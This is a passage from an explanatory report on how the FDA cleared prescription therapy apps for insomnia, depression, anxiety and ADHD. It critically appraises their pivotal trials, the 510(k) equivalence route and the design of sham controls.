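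These percentages include only participants who supplied a nine-week score, which 250 of 574 did in the SHUTi group and 342 of 575 did in the control group. People who found the program useless may have been less likely to supply one. If everyone without a score counts as a non-responder, as missing data did in the reSET trial, the response rates fall to 27% for SHUTi and 8% for the control group. The program still does much better than the control, but it helps a much smaller share of the people who start it.

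The second trial, at the University of Virginia, had 303 participants and lost far fewer of them than the first. Its control group could read a fixed set of online material about insomnia. Scores fell by 7.8 points with SHUTi and by 2.9 with the reading material. The difference between groups was smaller after a year but still present. Together, the two trials are strong evidence that the program improves insomnia.

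### The later clearances

After Somryst, four years passed before the FDA cleared another therapy app in this class. It then cleared four within about five months.

| Product | FDA decision | Predicate | Pivotal trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| reSET (substance use) | 14 September 2017 | None (De Novo) | 507 adults; usual treatment as control |
| reSET-O (opioid use) | 10 December 2018 | reSET | 170 adults; usual treatment with rewards as control |
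| Somryst (insomnia) | 23 March 2020 | reSET | 1,149 and 303 adults; health website and insomnia reading material as controls |
| Rejoyn (depression) | 30 March 2024 | reSET | 386 adults; sham app as control |
| MamaLift Plus (postpartum depression) | 22 April 2024 | Somryst | 141 women; sham app as control |
| Sleepio, sold as SleepioRx (insomnia) | 5 August 2024 | Somryst | 336 adults; sleep hygiene education as control |
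| Daylight, sold as DaylightRx (generalised anxiety) | 30 August 2024 | Somryst | 351 adults; anxiety education as control |

The predicates form two short lines, one starting with reSET and the other with Somryst. The 510(k) route was extended to schizophrenia in July 2026 with Motivista.

MamaLift Plus is an eight-module CBT course by Curio Digital Therapeutics. Its trial enrolled women with mild to moderate depression who had given birth within the previous three months. It excluded those who reported more than rare thoughts of self-harm. According to Innolitics' *MamaLift Plus* page, 86% of women using the app and 24% using the sham had improved after eight weeks by at least 4 points on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a self-completed questionnaire.

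The company's own summary lists several weaknesses in the study that found this large difference. Curio had planned for 210 participants but stopped at 141 for an interim analysis, to meet a deadline for responding to the FDA. Nobody checked whether the women had guessed which app they had, or tracked what other treatment they received. Researchers never asked participants directly about adverse events, and recorded them only when a participant typed certain keywords or her depression score rose.

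Missing data do not explain the result. Six women in the sham group gave no later score, and if all six had improved, the sham group's response rate would still have been only 37%. Unblinding is harder to rule out because the women rated their own symptoms. The trial ended at eight weeks, so it did not measure later relapse.

**Sleepio** belongs to this class of products, although Scott's November 2025 slide of the class omits it. The FDA database lists its clearance under section 882.5801, with the same product code as Somryst. Innolitics' *21 CFR 882.5801* page counts seven devices under the regulation, two of them for insomnia, whereas the slide shows six. Big Health's *US FDA Grants Clearance for DaylightRx* (2024) also describes Daylight as the company's second clearance. The omission was probably an oversight and doesn't affect Sleepio's legal status.

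Sleepio's trial results are less impressive than Somryst's. The 510(k) summary, on Innolitics, reports that insomnia scores after ten weeks were 2.4 points better with Sleepio than with education about sleep habits, an effect size of 0.6. Participants also spent about nine fewer minutes awake during the night. The 99% confidence interval for the time taken to fall asleep, another primary outcome, just included zero. The clearance covers patients aged 18 or over, although the trial enrolled only people aged 22 or over.

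Daylight had stronger results. In one trial, 175 adults with generalised anxiety disorder used the app and 176 had online education about anxiety (FDA, 2024). Average scores on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, fell from 15.6 to 7.9 with Daylight and from 16.1 to 11.7 with education. The effect size was 1.09, which is large for a psychological treatment.

The trial also reported remission in 71% of the Daylight group and 35% of the control group. Its definition of remission included anyone whom assessors rated "much improved", even though such a person may still have considerable anxiety. The education material also took less time than the app, so it did not fully control for time spent on treatment.

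Daylight's file is unusual in reporting possible harms. The investigators judged one case of worsening panic attacks to be probably related to the app. They considered several other events possibly related, including panic attacks in four people and thoughts of death or suicide in three. The Somryst file reports no adverse events among 1,452 participants in its two trials. Zero events among so many people over several weeks suggests that the investigators did not look very hard for unwanted effects.

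### How an insomnia app can be equivalent to an addiction app

"Substantially equivalent" seems an odd description of two apps that treat different disorders. The explanation lies in how broadly the FDA defines the intended use. Pear's argument for Somryst went through these steps:

1. **Choose a predicate.** Pear chose its own first app, reSET.
2. **Show the same intended use.** Pear described both apps as computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders. Treating insomnia instead of addiction changed the indications for use, but in Pear's view it did not create a new intended use.
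3. **Compare the technology.** Both products had an app for the patient, a dashboard for the clinician, and lessons in text, audio and video. Somryst's sleep diary was a minor difference that reflected the needs of people with insomnia.
4. **Show that the differences raise no new type of question.** For either app, the FDA has to ask whether the therapy works in the intended patients and whether the software delivers it properly. The answers may differ, but the questions are the same.
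5. **Answer those questions with data.** Pear supplied software tests and the two insomnia trials, and argued that Somryst met every special control for the class.

The FDA accepted that the two apps were equivalent when it cleared Somryst. The predicate gave Pear a legal category and a set of questions to answer, but no evidence that Somryst worked, because a trial in people with addiction cannot show that an app improves sleep.

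The same reasoning can cover larger differences. The FDA (2024) file on Rejoyn compares it with reSET, but Rejoyn combines CBT lessons with a memory exercise based on emotional faces and has no clinician dashboard. Otsuka, its maker, called the technological differences minor and relied on its own trial to show that they raised no new questions. Because the definition is so broad, the trial matters far more than how closely the products resemble each other.

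The special controls require "clinical data" but do not specify a randomised trial, a sham control, a minimum effect or a period of follow-up. The data can come from an earlier version of the product, as they did for reSET and Somryst.

### The dispute over 510(k) review

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee held a public hearing on generative AI on 6 November 2025. According to the FDA summary, Diana Zuckerman, president of the non-profit National Center for Health Research, said that 510(k) review is inappropriate for AI-based mental health tools. She wanted the FDA to make companies use De Novo classification or premarket approval instead, and to require randomised controlled trials. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen added that the FDA had already cleared digital devices on limited evidence.

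Scott had in effect answered the objection earlier that day when she explained that the existing regulations for digital therapeutics require special controls, including well-controlled clinical trials.

The table above supports Scott's description of current practice, since all seven products had at least one randomised trial in the disorder they treat. But her description is stricter than the regulation, which requires only clinical data, so the FDA could accept a weaker study for the next app without changing the rule.

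Zuckerman's objection is strongest on the meaning of equivalence. A 510(k) is supposed to show that a new device is as safe and effective as its predicate, yet nobody can say whether Somryst is as effective against insomnia as reSET is against addiction. Even where a comparison is possible, the FDA does not seem to demand similar results. Sleepio and Somryst treat the same disorder, and each had a trial against sleep education. Sleepio's advantage on the Insomnia Severity Index was 2.4 points after ten weeks, and Somryst's was 4.9 after nine. The trials had different participants, so the gap does not prove that Sleepio is weaker, but the results do not show that the two are equally effective either.

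De Novo review also produces a fuller public explanation. The reSET decision sets out how the FDA weighed benefits and risks, including its doubts about the rewards. For the 510(k) products, the public document is mainly a summary in which the company argues for equivalence.

But requiring a De Novo request for every app would not by itself produce better trials. reSET went through De Novo with an unblinded trial in which only one group could win prizes, whereas Rejoyn and MamaLift Plus went through 510(k) with sham-controlled trials. The FDA could address much of Zuckerman's concern by making the special controls more specific, for example by requiring a randomised trial with a credible control and complete follow-up. Companies would then have to meet the same evidence requirements whichever route they used.

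## How was a video game authorised as a treatment for ADHD?

On 15 June 2020 the FDA granted Akili Interactive's De Novo request for EndeavorRx, the first game-based treatment it had authorised (Mezher, 2020, *First video game-based treatment gets go ahead from FDA*). The main evidence was a trial in which children who played EndeavorRx improved more on a computerised attention test than children who played a word game. The two groups did not differ significantly on ratings of symptoms and daily impairment. The FDA authorised a narrow claim about attention as measured by computer, and experts disagree about its value to families.

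### How the game works

The player steers along a course by tilting a phone or tablet, and taps the screen when certain targets appear. The game is difficult because the player must do both at once. *Enhancing neural markers of attention in children with ADHD* explains that the player must constantly adjust the steering to hit some objects and avoid others, and must tap the right targets while ignoring distractors. Akili aims to train "interference management", the ability to keep to a task while something else competes for attention.

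The program measures how well the child does each task alone and both together, then sets the difficulty to match. *Two single arm trials of AKL-T01* (Stamatis, Farlow and colleagues, 2024) calls this a staircase algorithm. (AKL-T01 was Akili's development name for the game.) A staircase generally makes a task harder after success and easier after mistakes, which keeps the player near the limit of their ability. Akili's version also recalibrates from time to time as the child improves, so two children with the same prescription will play at different levels. Akili keeps the exact rules proprietary.

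A course is about 25 minutes of play a day, five days a week, for four weeks. The game sends reminders, and it locks once the child has finished the day's play. After a four-week break, the child can repeat the course if necessary, according to Albitar and colleagues.

### The STARS-ADHD trial

Akili sponsored the main trial, STARS-ADHD, which ran at 20 US research institutions from July 2016 to November 2017. *A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD (STARS-ADHD)* (2020) reports that the investigators screened 857 children and enrolled 348. All 348 were aged 8 to 12, had ADHD and were not taking medication for it.

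Most of the children the investigators turned away did not score badly enough on the Test of Variables of Attention (TOVA), which was both the entry test and the primary endpoint. TOVA is a deliberately dull computer task in which the child responds to targets and holds back when something else appears. The computer combines measures such as reaction time and its variability into one score. Scores below zero are typical of people with ADHD, and scores above zero are typical of people without it. To enter the trial, a child had to score −1.8 or lower.

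The investigators randomly assigned 180 children to EndeavorRx and 168 to a control game. Pharmaphorum's *Akili's game-like therapy improves attention in ADHD kids* describes the control as a challenging and engaging digital word game. It offered similar rewards on the same schedule, but it exercised different mental abilities and lacked the adaptive algorithm. Neither the families nor the investigators knew which children had the treatment. Because the games differed in both tasks and algorithm, the trial cannot show whether the adaptive difficulty contributed to the result.

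After four weeks, TOVA scores had risen by an average of 0.93 points with EndeavorRx and 0.03 points with the word game (p = 0.006). The 0.90-point difference corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.3.

Most of the children who played EndeavorRx still had impaired attention by this measure. Their average score rose from −5.1 to −4.2, and 11% finished above zero, according to a later FDA file. But 47% gained at least 1.4 points, the threshold the investigators had set in advance for a response to treatment.

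### What parents and clinicians saw

The trial had several secondary outcomes closer to everyday life. Clinicians rated ADHD symptoms, impairment and overall improvement, and parents completed a questionnaire on executive function. Both groups improved on these measures, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The difference in impairment, which favoured EndeavorRx, came closest to significance (p = 0.09).

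Opinions on whether attention had improved were also mixed. *Effectiveness of a digital therapeutic as adjunct to treatment with medication* (Kollins, Childress and colleagues, 2021) reports that 56% of parents and 73% of children in the EndeavorRx group thought playing had improved the child's ability to pay attention. *Game-based digital therapeutics for children and adolescents*, a review, notes that parents reported improvement significantly more often with EndeavorRx than with the word game. The children's opinions did not differ between the groups.

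In *Digital health interventions for children with ADHD*, a commentary published with the trial, Catalá-López and Hutton (2020) praised its size and blinding but criticised the investigators for leaving some children out of the main analysis after randomisation because of missing data or invalid tests. According to the review's figures, this affected 19 of 348 children, too few to be a major concern. Their other criticisms matter more. The trial lasted four weeks, which is short for a chronic condition, and it excluded children with other significant psychiatric diagnoses, which are common in children with ADHD.

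Few children had side effects. Twelve of the 180 children in the EndeavorRx group had side effects that the investigators thought were at least possibly related to treatment, compared with three of the 168 in the control group. The most common were reduced tolerance of frustration (five children) and headache (three). None was serious or led a child to stop treatment.

### Supporting studies in children

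The FDA's decision summary (reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN200026*) describes the four other studies in Akili's De Novo request. The largest was STARS-Adjunct, an open-label study of 206 children aged 8 to 14. Of these, 130 were taking stimulants that did not control their ADHD well enough, and 76 were taking no ADHD medication. All played EndeavorRx for four weeks, stopped for four weeks and then played for another four.

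After the first course, clinicians' ratings of impairment improved by 0.7 points in children on stimulants and 0.5 points in the others (p < 0.001 for both). The gains lasted through the break and grew during the second course. But the study had no control group, and Kollins and colleagues warn against treating its results as evidence of efficacy.

The STARS-ADHD results are a good reason to take that warning seriously. Symptom scores fell by an average of 6.6 points in STARS-Adjunct and 6.2 points in the EndeavorRx group of STARS-ADHD, but the fall in STARS-ADHD was not significantly larger than with the word game. Much of the improvement in STARS-Adjunct may therefore have come from expectation, attention from staff or natural changes in symptoms.

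STARS-Adjunct also found more side effects. Over two courses, 37 children (18%) had a side effect related to the game, and 27 of them became less tolerant of frustration. Three stopped playing for that reason.

The remaining studies were small:

- In a proof-of-concept study, 40 children with ADHD and 40 without it all played EndeavorRx. TOVA scores rose by 1.43 points in the children with ADHD and by a non-significant 0.39 in the others. Because everyone had the treatment, the second group was a comparison but not a control.
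- A randomised pilot included 19 children with both autism and ADHD, 11 of whom played EndeavorRx. Their TOVA scores improved, but not significantly.
- A pilot in children with sensory processing disorder, some of whom also had ADHD, gave the game to all 57 participants, including 24 healthy children.

Only STARS-ADHD and the autism pilot, then, compared EndeavorRx with another game.

### The 2020 decision

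The FDA received Akili's request on 16 April 2020 and granted it two months later, whereas its review of reSET had taken 16 months. In the meantime, a temporary pandemic policy allowed Akili to release the game.

The game was authorised "to improve attention function as measured by computer-based testing" in children aged 8 to 12 with primarily inattentive or combined-type ADHD and a demonstrated attention problem. The indication includes a warning that patients may not show benefits in typical behavioural symptoms, such as hyperactivity, and a recommendation to use the game as part of a wider programme that may include medication, therapy or educational support.

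This wording fits the trial well, but the FDA was less careful in its announcement. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the agency's device centre, called EndeavorRx "a non-drug option for improving symptoms associated with ADHD" (FDA, 2020). A parent who read only that sentence would expect more benefit than the label describes.

In weighing benefits against risks, the FDA relied on all five studies together. It cited three main benefits:

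- **Normal scores.** Across the studies, 34.5% of treated children moved into the normal range on at least one objective measure of attention. This is a generous criterion, because a child could meet it on one measure and remain impaired on the others.
- **Schoolwork.** In STARS-Adjunct, children whose TOVA scores rose by at least 0.9 points also improved on reading and maths tests, whereas the others did not improve significantly. This suggests that TOVA captures something relevant to school. But children who try harder at one test may also try harder at another, so the link does not prove that the game improved schoolwork.
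- **Symptoms and impairment.** The FDA noted that these results favoured EndeavorRx over the control, although its own summary acknowledges no statistically meaningful difference on the parent and clinician rating scales.

The agency also considered the views of families. In one market research study, about 90% of caregivers said they would ask a doctor for a digital treatment with EndeavorRx's profile. This is evidence of demand for an alternative to drugs, but it does not show that the treatment helps patients.

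Of 538 participants, 50 (9.3%) had side effects related to treatment, none of them serious. The 538 appear to include 81 children without ADHD, who were enrolled in two of the studies. Without them the rate would be about 11%, which is still low. The FDA concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the risks.

### The class for ADHD software

The decision created a new type of class II device. The classification had applied since June 2020, and the FDA's *Classification of the Digital Therapy Device for Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (2024) added it to the federal regulations as 21 CFR 882.5803. It covers software that provides therapy for ADHD "or any of its individual symptoms" alongside clinician-supervised treatment, so a product can treat inattention alone. Cenextra's makers could also try to use the classification if their games succeed in further trials.

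The FDA named six groups of risks and the controls that address each.

| Risk | Controls |
|---|---|
| Ineffective treatment, leading to worse or uncontrolled symptoms | Clinical testing; labelling |
| Software failure that delays access | Software verification and validation; labelling |
| Frustration, emotional reaction, dizziness, nausea, headache, eye strain or joint pain | Clinical testing; software verification, validation and hazard analysis; labelling |
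| Seizure | Clinical testing; labelling |
| Screen addiction | Clinical testing; labelling |
| Decreased sleep quality | Clinical testing; labelling |

The special controls require clinical testing that uses a validated measure of effectiveness and records all adverse events. The software and labelling requirements, including the warnings about standalone use and medication, are much the same as those for the class created for reSET.

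Clinical testing offers limited protection against some of these risks. STARS-ADHD excluded children with a history of seizures other than those caused by fever, so it provides little information about the children most at risk of seizures. The label advises parents of a child with photosensitive epilepsy to consult the child's healthcare provider. Screen addiction may also take longer to develop than the trial's four weeks. The daily lock limits time spent on EndeavorRx but not on other games.

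In the regulation, "validated measure" can mean a test such as TOVA, so a company does not have to show better behaviour or schoolwork. The regulation also does not restrict the class to prescription devices, as the one for computerised behavioural therapy does, which left room for an over-the-counter product.

### Teenagers and adults

Akili next tested the game in two trials with older groups. Stamatis and colleagues, who included Akili employees, report both trials in one paper. Neither trial had a control group. Both required a TOVA score of −1.8 or lower at entry and allowed participants to continue stable ADHD treatment.

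The adolescent trial enrolled 162 people aged 13 to 17 for four weeks. TOVA scores rose by 2.64 points among the 146 participants analysed, almost three times the gain in STARS-ADHD. Symptom scores fell by 4.6 points, somewhat less than in the younger children, although the teenagers started with milder symptoms. Four participants had side effects.

On 13 December 2023 the FDA cleared EndeavorRx for ages 8 to 17, with the original version as the predicate. In the 510(k) summary, Akili gives three main reasons for omitting a control group from the new trial: STARS-ADHD had already shown that the product worked, both trials used the same endpoint, and TOVA scores show little or no placebo effect.

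The third reason has some support. *Testing a Digital Therapeutic for ADHD*, the supplement to the paper by Stamatis and colleagues, cites three controlled trials of this game and similar treatments in which the control groups' TOVA scores did not improve. But those trials do not rule out a placebo effect in teenagers, which the label warns may have inflated the result. Akili calculated that the gain would still have been statistically significant against a similar-sized control group that improved by up to 1.7 points, but the true benefit could be much smaller than 2.64 points.

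Akili launched EndeavorOTC, a game for adults, on 7 June 2023, before seeking FDA clearance (Medtech Insight, *Akili Introduces Adult Version Of Video Game Therapy To Lessen ADHD Symptoms*). The FDA cleared it on 14 June 2024 (Innolitics, *EndeavorOTC*).

In the six-week adult trial, TOVA scores improved by an average of 6.46 points, seven times the gain in STARS-ADHD. Symptom scores fell by 8.3 points, and quality of life rose by 7.8 points on a self-completed questionnaire. About 5% of participants had side effects, mainly nausea and headache.

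There are several reasons to doubt that adults benefit seven times as much as children:

- **Dropout.** Of 221 participants, 75 (34%) left the trial early, and the main analysis covered only 153.
- **Early end.** Akili had planned to enrol at least 301 people. It stopped because recruitment was slow and the adolescent results were stronger than expected.
- **Extreme scores.** The average score at the start was −8.7, and one participant scored below −41. Very poor scores tend to move closer to the average on a second test, even without treatment. The median gain was 4.9 points, well below the mean.

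Medical Device Network's *Akali swings FDA approval for first ADHD treatment game* reports the most favourable figure, that 83% of patients responded to treatment. These were the 127 of 153 people in the analysis who gained at least 1.4 points on TOVA. Counting participants left out of the analysis as non-responders lowers the rate to 57%.

The instructions from Akili (2024) limit the over-the-counter product to adults with ADHD "who have a demonstrated attention issue". The trial used the TOVA test to establish this, but someone who downloads the game at home may never have taken it.

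### Prismira

Prismira, which Lumos Labs has renamed LumosityRx, is a prescription product for adults aged 22 to 55. It consists of 13 short games adapted from the company's brain-training app, Lumosity (Law, 2025, *FDA greenlights Lumos Labs' digital ADHD therapeutic*). Patients play for about 15 minutes a day over nine weeks. They swipe and tap, without the simultaneous steering that EndeavorRx requires. The consumer app remains outside device regulation because of its intended use. Lumosity's *ADHD Treatment Powered by Brain Training* states that the app is not intended to treat any medical condition.

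The FDA cleared Prismira on 13 June 2025, with EndeavorRx as its predicate. Unlike Akili's adult trial, the GAMES trial was randomised, double-blind and sham-controlled. It enrolled 560 adults, but the main analysis included only the 456 who completed treatment and follow-up. Lumos calls this an intent-to-treat analysis, but that term normally means analysing all randomised participants. About 19% of each group dropped out, so dropout is less likely to have favoured one group.

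According to the company's summary in the FDA file, TOVA scores rose by 1.09 points with Prismira and 0.30 with the sham. The difference of 0.78 points was statistically significant (p = 0.015), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 1.41 and an effect size of about 0.2. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045) when the analysts included outlying scores they had judged unreliable.

Lumos acknowledges that the average gain was below 1.4 points, the accepted minimum for a clinically important change, but notes that it was larger than the 0.93 for EndeavorRx. However, EndeavorRx had a larger advantage over its control (0.90 points) than Prismira had over its sham (0.78), although the trials differed too much for a firm ranking.

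On five secondary measures, including inattention symptoms, executive function and daily impairment, the Prismira group did not differ significantly from the sham group. But clinicians who did not know which games a patient had played rated overall improvement higher in the Prismira group (p = 0.0087). This is the best evidence that any of these products has a benefit someone could notice outside a test. It is still tentative, because with six secondary measures, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.0083, which this result narrowly misses.

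Contrary to what a consumer might expect, adults need a prescription for Prismira, which was tested in a sham-controlled trial, but not for EndeavorOTC, whose adult trial had no control group.

### Does a better test score matter?

When the STARS-ADHD results appeared, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at a video game-like digital intervention* collected comments from four specialists. Philip Asherson, a psychiatrist at King's College London, accepted that the game improved TOVA scores but questioned whether the improvement was clinically meaningful.

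Asherson's argument rests partly on earlier research in which working memory training improved children's performance on memory tasks without significantly improving their ADHD. STARS-ADHD seemed to follow the same pattern. Asherson also noted that many children with ADHD do not score poorly on TOVA. Poor scores might therefore reflect a separate difficulty that often accompanies ADHD, in which case correcting it would not necessarily help a child concentrate in class.

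The GAMES trial later supported the observation about TOVA. It enrolled adults with ADHD without selecting them for poor TOVA scores. Their median score at the start was close to zero, so about half already scored in the range typical of people without ADHD.

Another problem is that the treatment resembles the test. Both EndeavorRx and TOVA require the player to respond to targets and not to anything else. A child who practises this for four weeks may improve at similar computer tasks without getting better at listening to a teacher.

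Louise Theodosiou of the Royal College of Psychiatrists wanted a treatment to show improvement in family life, social life and education. Elizabeth Liddle of the University of Nottingham was more positive. She argued that the trial was meant only to establish an effect on attention skills, and that real-life benefits were a question for later studies.

Akili and the FDA can answer the critics in three ways. First, the indication is limited to what the trial found and includes a warning that behaviour may not improve. Second, the risks are small, and Lumos argues in the Prismira file that even a small benefit would then justify use. Third, the supporting studies found improvements in symptoms and impairment.

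The narrowness of the claim is a good argument that the label is accurate, but it does not give families a reason to want the product. Low risk is a stronger reason, especially for children who cannot tolerate medication or whose parents refuse it. But the first risk the FDA lists for this class of device is ineffective treatment, and a family that relies on a game may delay a treatment that works better. The required warnings about medication and standalone use reduce that risk only if families follow them.

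The supporting studies are the weakest of the three defences because most had no control group. Across the trials, TOVA gains also had little relation to the share of participants whose ADHD symptoms fell by at least 30%, a common threshold for meaningful improvement.

| Trial | Control | Average TOVA gain with treatment | Symptoms down by 30% or more with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARS-ADHD (ages 8 to 12) | Word game | 0.93 | 24% |
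| Adolescent trial (ages 13 to 17) | None | 2.64 | 27% |
| Adult trial (18 and over) | None | 6.46 | 33% |
| GAMES, Prismira (ages 22 to 55) | Sham | 1.09 | 30% |

TOVA scores rose about six times as much in the adult trial as in GAMES, but almost the same share of people in each trial had a meaningful fall in symptoms. The comparison is rough because the trials differed in age group, length and medication, but it suggests that a large rise in TOVA score is a poor guide to how much a person's symptoms will improve.

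There are two better arguments that the games may help in daily life. Bruno Bonnechère, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, pointed out that the control group's word game in STARS-ADHD was itself mentally demanding. If it also helped, the trial would have underestimated the benefit of EndeavorRx over no treatment. Albitar and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of 14 randomised trials of game-based treatments, with 1,183 participants, in which parents and teachers reported less inattention and hyperactivity than in control groups. However, medication worked better, and a pooled result for many games does not establish that any one of them works. Albitar and colleagues still list limited transfer to daily life as a weakness of EndeavorRx.

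Marketing can present a change in scores as a change in daily life. Lumosity advertises an average rise of 8.7 points on a quality-of-life questionnaire as something users could notice in their personal lives, "not just in a test". That figure covers only people who played the treatment games, and the 510(k) summary gives no corresponding result for the sham group, so a prospective patient cannot tell how much of the rise came from the games. Quality of life rose by almost as much in Akili's adult trial, which had no control group.

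## How is an app tested against a placebo, and what did the depression and schizophrenia trials show?

In trials of treatment apps, a digital control, or sham app, takes the place of a placebo pill. In Mirai, a recent trial of Rejoyn for depression, patients improved slightly more with Rejoyn than with the sham app, but the difference was not statistically significant in the planned primary analysis. In CONVOKE, a recent trial of Motivista for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, patients improved only modestly more with Motivista than with the sham app, but the difference was statistically significant in the planned primary analysis.

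### Why the choice of control matters

Patients in psychiatric trials often improve on a placebo, partly because many enrol when their symptoms are at their worst. In the Mirai trial, staff also contacted every participant by phone or video each week for six weeks, and everyone kept taking an antidepressant. Patients using the sham app improved by about 7 points on a 60-point depression scale, 80% as much as those using Rejoyn.

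PEAR-004, an earlier app for schizophrenia, shows why trials need a control group. It seemed effective in an early study without one, but a larger trial found no significant advantage over a control app in reducing positive symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions, according to the CONVOKE protocol, *Effectiveness, Engagement, and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic* (Lakhan, Dorner-Ciossek and colleagues, 2025).

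A waiting list is better than no control because it accounts for improvement over time. But people on a waiting list know they are not being treated. They have no new reason to feel hopeful, they usually get less attention, and some may put off seeking other help while they wait. The app's measured benefit therefore includes the effects of hope and attention as well as those of its therapy.

If the Mirai trial had used a waiting-list group that improved by only 3 points, Rejoyn would have shown, in the same patients, an advantage of about 6 points instead of 1.8 and an effect size of about 0.7 instead of 0.2.

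Hudgens, Purnajo and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial*, list the sham control as a limitation of Mirai because it may produce a smaller effect size than a waiting list would. They are right about the effect size, but a sham is meant to remove the effect of expectation. A waiting-list trial tests instead whether patients do better with the app than with nothing. If hope and attention explain the whole benefit, an ordinary wellness app might help just as much.

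### How to build a digital control

The FDA described the designs it looks for in its November 2025 briefing, a discussion document that is not binding guidance. Clinical trials of psychiatric apps typically randomise patients to the treatment or to a sham or active control. The briefing lists several ways to make the two apps comparable, besides matching how long and how often patients use them:

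- The two should be similarly easy to use and take patients through similar steps.
- The control should copy the treatment's non-therapeutic features, such as its sounds, images and game mechanics.
- The content should be similar, minus the treatment itself.

The agency also expects the company to choose its outcome measures in advance and to show improvements that matter clinically. How long a trial should last depends on the course of the disorder and the length of the treatment.

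The last item in the list is the hardest to satisfy, because someone has to decide which part of the app is the treatment. Patients may see that the control is a dummy if it leaves out too much, but a control that keeps too much may help them and hide a real effect. Lakhan and colleagues give the example of Actissist, another schizophrenia app, which did no better than an app for monitoring symptoms. Actissist may not work, or monitoring symptoms may itself help.

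The designers of the Mirai and CONVOKE controls made different choices.

| | Mirai | CONVOKE |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment app | Memory exercise with emotional faces, CBT lessons, text messages | Lessons, personal goals, skills practice, daily check-ins, messages |
| Control app | Memory exercise with shapes, text messages | Lessons about schizophrenia, daily check-ins, messages |
| Left out of the control | Emotional faces and all CBT content | Goals, skills practice and other therapeutic techniques |
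| Length of treatment | 6 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Who rated the main outcome | Independent raters | Independent raters |

The CONVOKE control is more convincing than the Mirai sham because it is recognisably about the patient's illness. The Mirai sham matched Rejoyn's face exercise in time and attention, but it had nothing in place of the 18 animated CBT lessons, which last two to five minutes each and come with written material and activities to do outside the app. The Rejoyn group therefore had more to do and more reason to believe that their app was a treatment for depression. Both differences would tend to favour Rejoyn.

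### How blinding can fail

Blinding patients to an app is harder than blinding them to a pill. A placebo tablet can look identical to the drug, but the active part of an app is largely what the patient sees and reads. A person with depression may well notice that a placebo app about remembering shapes never mentions mood.

Investigators can reduce this problem by hiding the hypothesis as well as the assignment. In CONVOKE, staff told participants that the study was comparing two digital treatments, either of which might or might not work. Everyone downloaded the same "study app", and an access code determined which version opened. The Mirai investigators also hid the hypothesis from participants.

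Patients can still guess which app they have, and a guess can affect how they feel and what they report. Patients who get better may also conclude from their improvement that they have the real treatment. Staff may find out too, for instance if a patient describes a lesson during an interview. For this reason, separate staff in CONVOKE installed the app and checked that patients used it, and independent raters assessed the main outcome in both trials. Those raters had less contact with the patients but still depended mainly on what patients told them.

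The FDA's briefing recommends testing the blinding procedures before a pivotal trial begins, with an independent evaluation. It also recommends that staff give comparable training on both apps.

Lakhan and colleagues suggest checking after a trial whether the two groups used their apps equally. In Mirai, patients given Rejoyn completed an average of 15.1 of 18 sessions, and those given the sham completed 15.4. Kuntz reports that in CONVOKE, 70.4% of the Motivista group and 76.5% of the control group kept using their app regularly through week 15.

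Those figures make it unlikely that many control patients recognised their app as a dummy and gave up on it, but they are weak evidence that blinding succeeded. A simpler app may be easier to keep using, and the Mirai investigators reminded people who missed sessions. Asking participants which app they think they have would be a more direct test, preferably early on, before any improvement can influence their answers.

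### The Mirai trial

Rejoyn is a six-week course for adults aged 22 and over. In each of its 18 sessions, the patient does a memory exercise and a short CBT lesson. The exercise shows a series of faces expressing happiness, sadness, surprise or disgust. For each face, the patient decides whether the emotion matches the one shown a certain number of faces earlier. The exercise gets harder as that number increases.

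The theory is that the exercise strengthens the connection between the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control emotion, and the amygdala, which helps to generate it, by activating both at once. This theory comes from Psychiatric Times' *A Digital Therapeutic (CT-152) as Adjunct To Antidepressant Medication* (2026), a video that Otsuka, Rejoyn's maker, sponsored and whose presenters were paid consultants. (CT-152 was Rejoyn's development name.) The Mirai trial did not test the theory. Its sham lacked both the faces and the lessons, so the trial also cannot show which of them was responsible for any benefit.

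The trial began in February 2021, and its main phase finished in October 2022, according to its protocol, *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-152)*. The investigators screened 1,034 people and randomly assigned 194 to Rejoyn and 192 to the sham. All had major depressive disorder, and their symptoms had fallen by less than half after at least six weeks on an antidepressant.

The primary endpoint was the change in score on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) after six weeks. A rater scores each of ten symptoms from 0 to 6, so the total runs from 0 to 60, and a higher score means worse depression. Participants' average score at the start was 28.4.

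The planned primary analysis covered 354 people who had used their app at least once and had a MADRS score both at the start and later. Scores fell by 9.03 points with Rejoyn and 7.25 with the sham, a difference of 1.78 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 3.60, p = 0.0568). The investigators had set the significance threshold at 0.049, so **Mirai's primary result was not statistically significant**. Otsuka acknowledges this in its summary in the FDA file.

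A p-value of 0.0568 means that if Rejoyn were no better than the sham, about 57 in every 1,000 such trials would show a difference at least this large in either direction by chance. To count as a success, the trial needed a figure below 50. A near miss is not evidence that Rejoyn has no effect, but the threshold is useful only if investigators accept the result of the analysis they chose beforehand. Otherwise they could try several analyses and report the most favourable.

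### Other results from Mirai

The file also reports other measures and a second analysis of the MADRS that includes everyone the investigators randomised.

| Measure after six weeks | People analysed | Rejoyn | Sham | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in MADRS score (planned primary analysis) | 354 | 9.03 | 7.25 | 1.78 | 0.0568 |
| Fall in MADRS score (everyone randomised) | 386 | 8.78 | 6.66 | 2.12 | 0.0211 |
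| Fall in PHQ-9 score (patients' own ratings of depression) | 354 | 6.68 | 5.10 | 1.58 | 0.0029 |
| Fall in CGI-S score (clinicians' ratings of overall severity) | 354 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.0098 |
| Fall in GAD-7 score (anxiety) | 354 | 3.41 | 2.64 | 0.77 | 0.0705 |
| MADRS score at least halved | 354 | 28.4% | 20.4% | 8.0 percentage points | 0.0884 |
| Remission | 354 | 17.0% | 13.6% | 3.4 percentage points | 0.3901 |

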